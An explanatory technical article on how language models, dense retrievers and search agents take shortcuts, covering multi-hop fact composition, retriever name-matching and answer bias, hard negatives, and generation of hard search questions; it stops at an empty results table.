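These scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more text to process before it replies. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and Opus 17% on two-step questions. A model using a direct link from rubidium to the novelist should not need the extra processing, so the improvement is some evidence that the models were combining facts.

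The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google provides no way to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt instead started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without returning the reasoning. The scores also depend on how well known the facts are, and Opus 4's score rose to 52% on a set with more familiar facts. The scores can't be compared directly with latent composability because they count every question, including those where the model lacked one of the facts.

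*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested each model only on facts it knew. Its questions linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

The researchers then put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. The models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. They could evidently follow a short chain without writing it down, so their difficulty with the same chains from memory must involve how they retrieve the facts.

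The memory scores may still include some shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain, but they did not search ordinary text for entities that appear together. Wikidata may have no link between *Jaws* and 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, while an article about the film mentions both.

Models scored between 36% and 71% on six-step chains when the prompt gave the facts with real names, and between 4% and 29% with invented names. With real names, models can use memory to help follow the chain. They could also use it to reject endings that seem unlikely for the person or thing in the question, which would raise their scores even if they didn't follow the chain. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

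Smaller models often fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), trained on up to a trillion tokens (word pieces). Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of those years. Even the largest models did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Some did slightly better, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

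### Learning the combination instead of the method

A model that answers a two-step question correctly may have learned to combine facts in general, or it may have learned that particular combination. Nobody can fully distinguish these possibilities in a commercial model with secret training data. Researchers have therefore trained models on invented facts, so that they know exactly what each model's training data contains.

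Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people. Each had one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The training text could include two-step statements, such as when somebody's friend was born, for one group of people, but only single facts for the other.

The small models in this experiment learned the single facts well. For people in the single-facts group, one model correctly answered 97% of questions about individual facts but only about 1% of questions that joined two of them. Adding two-step statements about the other group, in nine different ways, never raised accuracy on the joined questions above 2%. Making the model six times larger did not help either.

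For people who had appeared in two-step statements, the best model scored 78%, but this depended on how the statements were worded. If they always named the friend along with the friend's birthday, the model still scored only 2%. Scores of 54% and above came from training text that left the friend unnamed, which connects a person directly with the friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. Testing only these people would have suggested that the models had learned the reusable method.

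The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 774 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. However, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar failure in GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. After further training on invented facts, these models could not combine two of those facts without written reasoning. They could succeed when combining an invented fact with an ordinary one from pretraining. Direct links can't explain those successes, since no earlier text could have connected an invented fact with its consequence. So at least some models can combine facts internally, but being able to recall two facts does not guarantee that a model can combine them.

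### Looking for the bridge entity inside the model

If a model silently works out the bridge entity, as intended, some trace of that entity should appear in its internal state. Researchers can look for this trace with a technique called Patchscopes. They copy the model's internal state at some point in the question and insert it into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe what the state contains. If the model then writes "1984" for the Johansson question, the copied state contained the year.

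Yang and colleagues used this technique on their own questions. According to Pan and colleagues, models usually formed a representation of the bridge entity when they combined the facts, but did not form one on questions prone to shortcuts. This supports the idea that models use a different process when they answer such questions correctly.

A model that finds the bridge entity does not necessarily use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model on invented facts and some combinations of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the fact needed for the second step had been part of a combination in training, but its accuracy stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only on its own.

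In both cases the model had identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the researchers traced the failures to the later layers. When a model learns a single fact, the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, which they never learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own in training. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves share parameters, the upper layers could use anything the lower layers had learned, and the model succeeded on every kind of question.

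The order in which intermediate and final answers appear is harder to interpret in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On four-step questions, they could read the final answer from Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. A model that worked through the steps in order would need the bridge entity first. They suggest that the model recalls many related things early on, including the answer, and selects among them later. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions, which provide most of the evidence for step-by-step processing.

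Other researchers have tested whether a model recalls the individual facts when it answers. A method called knowledge neurons finds the units in a model whose activity contributes most to its statement of a given fact. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses the two-step question of who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice, a car made by General Motors. The researchers measured how active the neurons for each fact were when they asked about that fact directly, and again when they asked the two-step question. If the activity for either fact fell below a threshold during the two-step question, they counted a correct answer as a shortcut.

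By this measure, 44% of Mistral 7B's correct answers, 39% of Llama 2 7B's and 28% of Llama 3 8B's were shortcuts when the models answered immediately. The rates fell to 9%, 11% and 2% when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In most of the shortcuts, the model used the fact about the bridge entity but not the fact that leads to that entity. In the Holden example, a model taking this shortcut recalls that Mary Barra chairs General Motors without recalling who made the car. It might do this because the question is about a car company and few chairs of car companies are as famous as Barra.

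These percentages depend on where the researchers set the threshold, and on the assumption that the model uses the same neurons for a fact in every question. An intervention in the same study partly supports that assumption. Switching off the neurons for both facts made 77% of Mistral's correct answers wrong, compared with 9% for the same number of random neurons. Switching off only the neurons for the fact that leads to the bridge entity made about a third wrong. The answers that stayed correct may have been shortcuts, but the model could also have stored that fact in other neurons that the method missed.

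### When the facts change

A direct link gives the right answer only while the facts behind it stay the same. Ju and colleagues give the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. When Japan was the next host, the answer was Asia, and a model could have learned to associate the next Games directly with Asia. The answer changed to Europe once France became the next host.

In the notation used above, the change replaces the bridge entity *e₂* with a new one, *e₂′*. A model that takes the intended route now computes

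*r₂*(*e₂′*) = *r₂*(France) = Europe.

The direct link from *e₁* to *e₃* does not contain the host country, so updating the host country does not change the link, and the model still answers "Asia". If the Games had moved from Japan to South Korea instead, the link would still have given the right answer and nobody would have noticed the shortcut.

This also affects whether a stored combination should count as a shortcut. Someone who remembers that the next Games are in Asia has a good reason for the answer, even without remembering the country. For facts that never change, such as the birthplace of a dead author's mother, a reliable memory of the combination would always be right. But it can't replace reasoning when a test is meant to show what the model would conclude from new information.

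Ju and colleagues measured the problem through knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a model without retraining the whole model. They used three editing methods to change facts behind 3,000 questions in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and asked each multi-step question in three wordings. They counted a failure as a shortcut if the model gave the correct new answer to every single-step question but the old answer to the multi-step one.

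Their summary attributes about 20% of failures to shortcuts, but the detailed results report a share of all edited cases. In 15% to 24% of those cases, depending on the model and method, at least one of the three wordings produced a failure of this kind. When all three did, the head entity and the answer tended to appear together more often in Wikipedia, as one would expect if direct links were responsible.

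An old answer may also come from an edit that changes what the model says when someone asks who will host the Games, but leaves the old host in place when a longer question depends on that fact. The model would then go from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia, using both steps but an outdated fact. The count would not separate this case from a shortcut. The correlation with co-occurrence does not rule out this explanation either, because facts about frequently mentioned entities might be more firmly learned and harder to edit.

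The researchers also tried removing the direct links, which did more to prevent the old answers than to produce the correct new ones. For questions whose head entity and answer had appeared together more than ten times, they set to zero the neurons that contributed most to the old multi-step answer. In Llama 2, shortcut failures fell from 29–32% of cases to 21–25%. In GPT-J, they fell by less than four points. Successful edits increased by at most about three points, and with one editing method on Llama 2 they fell slightly.

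## Retrievers that match a name or an expected answer instead of the relation

The retriever that fetches documents for a model can take shortcuts too. For a question about where Conrad Hilton was born, it may pick passages that contain his name, whether or not they mention his birth.

Current systems often use a dense retriever, which compares texts as vectors. A query encoder, which is a neural network, turns the question *q* into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. A passage encoder does the same for every passage *p* in the collection. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

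*s*(*q*, *p*) = *E*_Q(*q*) · *E*_P(*p*).

The retriever returns the passages with the highest scores. Passage vectors don't depend on the question, so developers can compute them in advance and search millions of passages quickly. However, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that representing a whole passage with a single vector loses fine detail. A network that reads the question and the passage together keeps more of the detail, but it is too slow to run on every passage for every question. Developers mostly use such networks to reorder a short list from a faster retriever.

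### Why matching the name can be enough

Developers usually train dense retrievers with a contrastive loss, which compares the right passage *p*⁺ for a question with several wrong ones *p*ⱼ⁻:

*L* = −log [ exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) / (exp *s*(*q*, *p*⁺) + Σⱼ exp *s*(*q*, *p*ⱼ⁻)) ].

The loss is close to zero when the right passage scores well above all the wrong ones. Training adjusts the encoders' parameters using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Training therefore does little to strengthen a feature that would barely lower the loss further.

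The wrong passages often come from the same batch, the group of questions that the retriever processes together. The right passage for one question serves as a wrong passage for the others. This adds little computation, because the retriever has to encode those passages anyway.

Suppose a batch has four questions, about Hilton's birthplace, Scarlett Johansson's birth year, the composer of the Goldberg Variations and the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services. As a simplification, let the retriever give a passage *n* points if it has the right name and *m* points if it has the right relation. For the Hilton question, the right passage scores *n* + *m* and the other three score roughly 0, so

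*L* = log(1 + 3*e*^−(*n* + *m*)).

If *n* = 8 and *m* = 0, the loss is only 0.001, even though the retriever ignores the relation. The magnitude of the gradient for *m* is also about 0.001, so training does very little to make the retriever use the relation.

Now replace one of the wrong passages with one about Hilton's purchase of the Statler hotels. This passage also gets *n* points for the name, so it ties with the right passage as long as *m* = 0. The loss rises to about 0.69 and the gradient for *m* to about 0.5, roughly 500 times its earlier size. Leaving out the tiny contribution of the other two passages, the loss is now

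*L* ≈ log(1 + *e*^−*m*).

The name points have dropped out of the formula because both Hilton passages get them. Only the relation can lower the loss.

Real encoders don't score the name and the relation separately, and at the start of training both would help. But the name is usually more reliable. If another question in the batch also asks about a birthplace, its passage has the right relation but the wrong name, so only the name helps the encoder reject it.

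In *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval*, Gillick, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) trained a model to link names in a text to Wikipedia articles. The model could usually rank the right article above random wrong ones just by comparing the name with the article's title. This doesn't work for a sentence about "Costa" and an AC Milan forward, where only the context shows that Costa is the footballer Jorge Costa and not a coffee chain or a cruise line. The researchers therefore collected the wrong articles that the model ranked above the right one and trained it further on those. The first round raised accuracy a lot, and later rounds added less.

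A retriever can rely on names and still be bad at recognising them. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about particular entities, and found that dense retrievers did especially badly on questions about less common entities. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that DPR, an influential dense retriever from 2020, found the answer in its top 20 passages for 56.6% of these questions, compared with 70.8% for BM25, an older formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. BM25 can easily match a rare name because it compares words directly, but a dense retriever's encoder may never have learned a useful vector for that name.

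### Training on wrong passages about the same entity

Hard negatives are wrong passages that are difficult to tell from the right one. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) used BM25 to find hard negatives for DPR, choosing passages that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer. For a question about Hilton, many of these would be other passages about Hilton. The paper reports that adding one such passage per question improved the results substantially, but adding a second did not help further.

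In conversational search, a retriever has to use the earlier questions and answers as well as the latest question. If a conversation has already mentioned Russia and the World Cup, the retriever can return passages about both and ignore that the user is now asking who won. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, tested whether hard negatives make a retriever less dependent on this shortcut.

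Kim and Kim trained one retriever that saw the earlier conversation but never the latest question. It still had the right passage in its top ten for 46.5% of questions, compared with 59.1% for a retriever that saw both. The wrong passages used to train both retrievers came only from the same batch. When Kim and Kim added hard negatives, which were wrong passages that the second retriever ranked highly, its score rose from 59.1% to 76.1%. It gained 15.2 points on the first question of a conversation and 12.7 on questions that changed the topic, but only 7.3 on questions that stayed on topic. These differences are consistent with the retriever relying less on the earlier conversation, although it also had more room to improve on the first two kinds of question.

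In biomedical search, *Enhancing Document Retrieval for Curating N-ary Relations in Knowledge Bases* (Wang, 2025) used databases to find wrong documents that shared some of the question's entities. For a question about treatments for a particular gene variant, one such document mentions the variant but no treatment. Wang measured NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. Replacing random wrong documents with those found through the databases raised NDCG@10 from 14.4 to 16.3 for questions about cancer treatments and from 8.4 to 24.5 for questions about proteins.

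That comparison left out the wrong documents that most closely resembled right ones. Adding them in a separate test on the protein questions raised the score from 22.7 to 26.1, but slightly reduced the share of answers that appeared in the top ten documents.

Hard negatives are difficult in several ways, so these gains do not show that the mismatched relation was responsible. In *CA-HNM*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) tried to isolate the relation's effect using educational material. They used a map of the subject to choose wrong documents that conflicted with the question, for example because they covered a prerequisite of the topic or the wrong level. They compared these with wrong documents chosen without the map from about the same positions in the search results. The documents chosen with the map gave better average results in six of eight combinations of dataset, encoder and training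 loss, but the advantage was statistically clear in only four. Much of the benefit of hard negatives may therefore come from their general difficulty.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, used a language model to write wrong passages. The model listed everything a passage must contain to answer a question, then wrote passages that each failed exactly one of those requirements. One might describe an enzyme's structure when the question asks about its function. In the toy example, the passage about Hilton that leaves out his birthplace is of this kind.

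A retriever trained with only these generated passages as wrong answers averaged an NDCG@10 of 11.5 on four benchmarks, compared with 64.7 when BM25 found the wrong passages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to a new shortcut, which is recognising the style of generated text. Mixing three generated passages with 15 found by BM25, and adding a loss term that discourages this shortcut, raised the average to 66.6. Some of the generated passages changed an entity or a date instead of the relation, so the improvement is not entirely due to training on changed relations.

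Hard negatives can also be unlabelled correct answers. A passage that calls Hilton "a native of San Antonio, New Mexico" answers the question, but if the dataset lists a different passage as correct, training teaches the retriever to rank this one lower. On a large set of web searches, *RocketQA* (2020) reports a score of 26.0 with unfiltered hard negatives, compared with 32.4 with wrong passages from the same batch.

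### Exact names, short passages and early mentions

A retriever can score a passage without the answer above one that contains it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied this with pairs of passages that differed in one controlled respect. They built the pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked relations and the sentences that support them. The annotations let them move or remove the answer without accidentally leaving it somewhere else. Each comparison used 250 questions.

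In four of the comparisons both passages contained the answer, so an ideal retriever would score them about equally.

| What differed | Passage that scored higher | Passage that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the name | "Seyhun", as in the question | "Houshang Seyhoun" |
| Length | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by other text |
| Position | Answer at the beginning | Answer at the end |
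| Repetition | Two extra sentences with the name | Two extra sentences without it |

The first three differences had the strongest effects. Fayyaz and colleagues measured each effect with a paired *t*-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are statistically significant here. The test of short name forms gave 14.4 for Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, two dense retrievers. The effect is therefore consistent, but the *t*-statistic doesn't measure how often it would change the result of an ordinary search.

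Another comparison used two passages, one with the answer removed. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, in Italy, one passage began with the sentence naming the answer, Gonesse, in France, and the other with a sentence about where Leonessa is. Dragon+ and a related retriever were best at scoring the passage with the answer higher. A version of Contriever that had not been trained on labelled questions tended to score the passage *without* the answer higher. It had learned to match excerpts from the same document and distinguish them from excerpts of other documents, a task for which shared names and topics are often enough.

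Finally, the researchers combined several effects. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, for example, one passage repeated the title twice and then mentioned the game's mixed reviews. The other contained a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, with four sentences about a Nigerian town before it and four after. Six standard dense retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each word piece, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever, in 8.0%.

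Few real documents bury a fact in unrelated text, so these rates do not predict errors in everyday use. But a retriever can have this weakness and still score well on a standard benchmark. One of the Dragon retrievers got 0.8% on these pairs but had a Recall@10 of 75% on Natural Questions. Recall@10 measures how often the relevant passages appear among the first ten results.

The choice of passage also affected GPT-4o's answers. The model was right 93.6% of the time with the passage that contained the answer. With the passage that only repeated the name, it did about as well as with no passage. The researchers then added a sentence with a false answer to the name-only passage, and the retrievers still ranked it above the correct one every time. Reading this altered passage reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 34% compared with having no passage.

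### Searching for the answer the model expects

DPR's hard negatives never contain the answer, which allows another shortcut. A retriever that has already learned Hilton's birthplace can reject all of them by looking for "San Antonio", without checking the relation. Only a wrong passage with both the name and the answer would prevent this, such as one about the general store that Hilton's father ran in San Antonio.

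A retriever can associate a question with an expected answer because its encoder usually starts out as a language model, which learns many facts in pretraining. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether these facts influence retrievers' rankings. They took facts from LAMA, a test of memorised facts, and paired each usual answer with an alternative of the same type. For the citizenship of the politician Mukul Roy, the usual answer is India and the alternative is Bulgaria.

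They first measured how strongly each retriever favoured the usual answer before it saw any passage. To do this, they fed the retriever's internal representation of "Mukul Roy is a citizen of ___" into the word-predicting part of the original language model. If *u* is the incomplete sentence, *o*⁺ the usual answer and *o*⁻ the alternative, the object-knowledge score is

*x* = log *p*(*o*⁺ | *u*) − log *p*(*o*⁻ | *u*).

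For example, if India gets a probability of 60% and Bulgaria 0.1%, then *x* = log 600 ≈ 6.4. A score of 0 means the two are equally likely.

The researchers then compared how the retriever scored two pairs of passages:

- **Object contrast:** "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both have the right name and relation, so a retriever that used only those would have no reason to favour either country.
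- **Relation-object conflict:** "Mukul Roy died in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Only the second has the relation in the question, so a retriever that followed the relation would always score it higher.

They ran both tests on eight retrievers with 1,000 examples each. The correlations in the table measure how closely the object-knowledge score tracked the difference between the two passages' retrieval scores.

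| Retriever | Object contrast: correlation | Usual answer scored higher | Conflict: correlation | Wrong relation scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
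| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

Every retriever tended to give more weight to the usual answer when the object-knowledge score was higher. In the conflict test, for the half of examples with the highest object-knowledge scores, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the wrong relation higher 75% of the time, compared with 55% for the other half. But many other things affect the ranking. Even at the largest correlation, 0.52, object knowledge accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the score difference, and in the conflict test it accounts for at most 9%.

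A passage about the wrong relation can rank first because a dot product combines everything into a single total and doesn't require the relation to match. Suppose a retriever gives five points for Roy's name, two for the citizenship relation and three for the expected answer, India. The passage about Bulgarian citizenship gets 5 + 2 = 7 points, and the one about dying in India gets 5 + 3 = 8.

The results varied greatly between relations. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the wrong relation won 99.2% of the time for questions about manufacturers but never for questions about diplomatic relations. Some of the substitute relations were close to the original, such as "is owned by" in place of "is manufactured by", and a retriever could confuse those even without a bias toward a particular answer. But differences between relations do not explain the whole trend. When Avigad and colleagues calculated the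 conflict correlation separately for each combination of retriever and relation with at least 30 examples, it was positive in 75 of 91.

The correlations also stayed positive for every retriever when the object-knowledge score came from the original language model, before any retrieval training. This suggests that the expectations come at least partly from pretraining.

A retriever that prefers the expected answer cannot distinguish a false statement from a recent change. Ranking the sentence about Bulgarian citizenship low helps the user because the sentence is false, but if Roy became a Bulgarian citizen, a passage reporting it could contain the same sentence. The preference helps most when the model can already answer correctly, which is when the user least needs a search. When a company replaces its chief executive, the same preference can put old articles about the previous one above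 news of the change.

Questions with several valid answers raise a similar problem. If a disease has several treatments, a retriever that favours the best-known one may leave out the others. Avigad and colleagues tested this with QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers. They compared answers that the model ranked among its five most likely words with correct answers that it ranked below 20th. All eight retrievers tended to place evidence for the familiar answers higher. This test used real passages, so it is more realistic than the one with template sentences, but its results are harder to interpret because familiar answers may have more or clearer passages written about them.

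The main experiment has other limits. Its passages are single sentences made from templates, while real passages are longer and mention several entities and relations. It includes only answers that the model treats as a single token, which excludes most full names. It also includes only examples in which the model already favoured the usual answer, between 59% and 84% of those available, depending on the retriever. The percentages in the table therefore describe those cases, not factual questions in general. Because of this restriction, the favoured answer was always the one recorded in the database. Cases where the model favoured the alternative would have shown more directly whether the retriever follows the model's expectation or some other feature of the usual answer.

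### What a high retrieval score can hide

Suppose a test asks one question about each of 100 people, and the collection has five passages about each person. A retriever that only matches names can put all five passages in its top ten, so it gets a perfect Recall@10 without using the relation. A company might then use it to search files that contain 200 documents about each customer. If an employee asks when a customer's contract ends, and only one document has the date, choosing ten of the 200 by name alone finds it 5% of the time. The test had too few passages about each person to detect this problem.

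If users often change the subject, the retriever with the higher overall score can be the worse choice. In Kim and Kim's experiments, BM25 scored 65.1% overall and the dense retriever without hard negatives scored 59.1%. But on questions that changed the topic, BM25 found the right passage 36.3% of the time and the dense retriever 50.3%.

Checking the final answers may not expose the problem either. A language model that learned Hilton's birthplace in training can answer correctly when given a passage about his hotels, and the developer may credit the retriever. The failure appears only when the model hasn't learned the answer, as with the customer's contract.

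Multi-hop questions are even harder for a retriever that matches names, because the passage with the answer may not contain the name in the question. For a question about when a series with Emily Beecham premiered, her name leads to her biography, but the date is in the article about *Into the Badlands*, which may not mention her. An agent that issues many queries can then search for the series, but a system that searches only once has to find both passages from the original question.

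## Search questions that can be solved by a shorter path than intended

A search agent is a language model that can issue a query, read the results and decide what to search for next. Developers want to train such agents on questions that take many searches. People seldom write such questions, and paying them to do so is expensive, so developers usually generate them automatically. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes the common method, which is to follow links through a graph of facts from a starting entity to an answer, then make the details that would give the answer away vaguer.

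Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, generated about 3,000 questions this way:

1. Start at an entity in a knowledge graph, a database that links entities by relations such as "founder of".
2. Follow five to nine links. At each step, consider only entities with four to eight outgoing links, since very well-connected entities make answers predictable and poorly connected ones are dead ends. A language model picks the one that best fits the path so far.
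3. Choose an attribute of the last entity as the answer.
4. Have a language model write a question that describes the path in vague terms.
5. Discard the question if GPT-4o, with basic search tools, answers it in any of four attempts.

*Search More, Think Less* (2026) gives examples of the vague terms. "Founded in 1949" becomes "founded in the late 1940s", and Steve Jobs becomes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with "S".

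A developer can easily lengthen the intended path to an answer, but a model using a search engine doesn't have to follow it. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) points out that a single lookup can replace the long job of listing and checking candidates.

### One clue that makes the others unnecessary

The following question is made up for illustration. A hotelier from New Mexico founded a company that bought a rival chain in the 1950s. The rival chain's founder had advertised "a room and a bath for a dollar and a half". Who was that founder?

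The intended route takes three searches, each of which uses a name found in the one before:

New Mexico hotelier → Conrad Hilton → Statler Hotels → Ellsworth Statler.

But an agent can also search for the slogan. The first result will probably name Statler, so the agent never needs to find out who bought his hotels.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, offer a way to analyse such questions. They treat a question as a set of constraints, or conditions that the answer must meet. The hotel question has three:

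- *c₁*: he founded a hotel chain that another company bought in the 1950s.
- *c₂*: a hotelier from New Mexico founded the company that bought his chain.
- *c₃*: he used the slogan.

For any set of constraints *P*, let Ans(*P*) be the set of candidates that satisfy every constraint in *P*. *P* is an identifying subset if Ans(*P*) contains only the right answer. Several people satisfy *c₁*, but only Statler satisfies both *c₁* and *c₂*, so {*c₁*, *c₂*} is an identifying subset. The set {*c₃*} is also an identifying subset because only Statler satisfies *c₃*.

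Now let *Q*(*P*) be the smallest number of searches that can confirm every constraint in *P* for the right answer, starting with only the information in the question. The cost of the cheapest identifying route is

*C* = min *Q*(*P*), taken over all identifying subsets *P*.

If each search returns one fact, *Q*({*c₁*, *c₂*}) = 3 and *Q*({*c₃*}) = 1, so *C* = 1. Making the path to Hilton longer, for example by describing his birthplace through its neighbouring towns, leaves *C* at 1. Deleting the slogan instead raises *C* to 3.

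Deng and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the cost of a search. They imagine a solver with no prior knowledge of the subject. It can search only for names and values that it got from the question or from earlier results, and it answers only when its evidence confirms an identifying subset. Let *D* be the lowest average number of searches that any strategy of this kind needs in its successful runs. Then

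*D* ≥ *C* ≥ min max{*M*(*P*), *d*(*P*)}, again over all identifying subsets *P*.

*M*(*P*) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the solver already knew every name to search for. *d*(*P*) is the number of searches that must happen in sequence because each depends on a result of the previous one. In the hotel question, both equal 3 for {*c₁*, *c₂*} and 1 for {*c₃*}.

Every successful run confirms some identifying subset, so it is one of the routes over which *C* takes the minimum and can't be shorter than the shortest of them. These routes include ones that the question's author never thought of.

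A low *C* means a short route exists, but an agent may still miss it. For example, an agent given the hotel question might start by looking up hoteliers from New Mexico. *D* counts only successful runs, so a strategy that rarely succeeds could still have a low *D*. Nobody can calculate these quantities for the open web, because that would require knowing every candidate and every page.

Deng and colleagues call any of these shorter routes a shortcut, a broader definition than the one used here. If an agent finds a reliable page showing that the slogan was Statler's, it has good evidence for its answer, and the question is just easy, like the one about *The Babadook*. Easy questions are still a problem for a developer who wants to train or test long searches.

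### Four ways to shorten a search

Deng and colleagues built a system called FORT to generate questions without cheap routes. It targets four risks.

A single page may support several clues, which the paper calls evidence co-coverage. If one article about Statler's hotels also describes the sale and Hilton's origins, *M*({*c₁*, *c₂*}) drops from 3 to 1. In one real example, the question asks for a holding company that grew out of businesses in Apia, Samoa, started by someone from the hospitality industry. The agent put these details into its first query, and a single search result named Grey Investment Group and described its tourism business and its assets across the Pacific.

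FORT tries to prevent this by taking facts from different sources, including Wikidata, ordinary web pages, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also combines facts into new ones. For example, if one page mentions a singer's concert at a certain hall and another mentions a different singer's concert there, the question can say that the two singers performed at the same venue, which probably no page states directly.

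A single clue may also be enough, like Statler's slogan. In another example, the agent had to find a year that fit four clues, including a convention on refugees and a grappling match in a country crossed by the Paraná River. It searched only for the clue about the first regular colour broadcasts on a US television network, in late June, and the results pointed to 1951. To avoid such clues, FORT has a language model choose facts that fit many candidates. For Marie Curie, "worked at a university in France" would be acceptable, but "won Nobel Prizes in two different scientific fields" would identify her.

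Names, numbers and distinctive phrases in a question can create shortcuts because an agent can search for them directly. If the hotel question mentioned Hilton, the agent could skip the first search, and *d*({*c₁*, *c₂*}) would fall from 3 to 2. A question about a Canadian union leader included the leader's remark that people want to work, not protest. The agent searched for the remark almost word for word and found Jack Munro's name in the results.

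FORT replaces names with descriptions such as "the institution" and exact values with vaguer ones. For example, 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and 17,921 becomes a five-digit prime number whose digits add up to 20. Where possible, it also starts from a loop of linked facts in Wikidata, so it can describe entities by their relations to each other without naming them.

Finally, a model may already know the answer. One question leads from a coastal town to a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, and then to a naval battle and the death of a legendary queen. The agent suggested Cleopatra before its first search, then searched for her by name. The lower bound doesn't cover this because it assumes a solver with no such knowledge. FORT therefore prefers obscure starting entities, especially those without an English Wikipedia page. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) instead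 builds questions from recent facts and filters out the widely publicised ones.

After writing a draft question, FORT runs a strong search agent on it. FORT makes the clues less revealing if the agent solves the question with fewer than 30 retrieval calls, and clearer if the agent fails. In one easy draft, the task was to name the director of a film released in the same year as an aviation incident. The clues were that the Soviet Union had shot down the target and that the incident had begun at a place with four runways. In the revised question, the clues are only that "a certain country" shot it down during the Cold War and that the incident began at an international airport.

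Deng and colleagues report that these revisions fixed 70% of the easy drafts. The average number of retrieval calls for such drafts rose from 28.7 to 55.6.

### When the answer first appears

Since nobody can calculate the cheapest route on the open web, Deng and colleagues measure what an agent does in its successful runs:

- **Solving cost:** the number of retrieval calls.
- **Answer hit time:** the first round in which the right answer appears, either in the retrieved text or in the model's own writing. A round is one turn by the model, which can include several calls.
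- **Answer before evidence:** whether the model names the right answer before it appears in any retrieved text.

The number of retrieval calls can be misleading without the round in which the answer first appears. *OpenSeeker* (2026) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 11,700 generated examples for training search agents. When Deng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 of its questions, the successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer appeared by round 2.5 on average. In 20% of these runs, the model named the answer before finding it. Most of the searching came after the answer had appeared, unless the model made most of its calls in the first few rounds.

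Those later searches may still have been useful, because the agent may not have recognised the answer or may have been checking the remaining clues. An early hit can also be a coincidence, since an answer such as 1951 may appear on a page about something else.

The third measure is fairly reliable, even though it uses simple text matching. Annotators who checked 200 runs agreed that the model had named the answer early in 89 of the 100 flagged runs and in only three of the other 100. They checked only when the answer appeared, so the model could have guessed it rather than recalled it.

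Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The table gives the results for FORT, OpenSeeker, DeepDive and two other open datasets, InfoSeek and REDSearcher. All columns except the first cover only successful runs.

| Dataset | Questions solved | Retrieval calls | Round in which the answer appears | Model names the answer before finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
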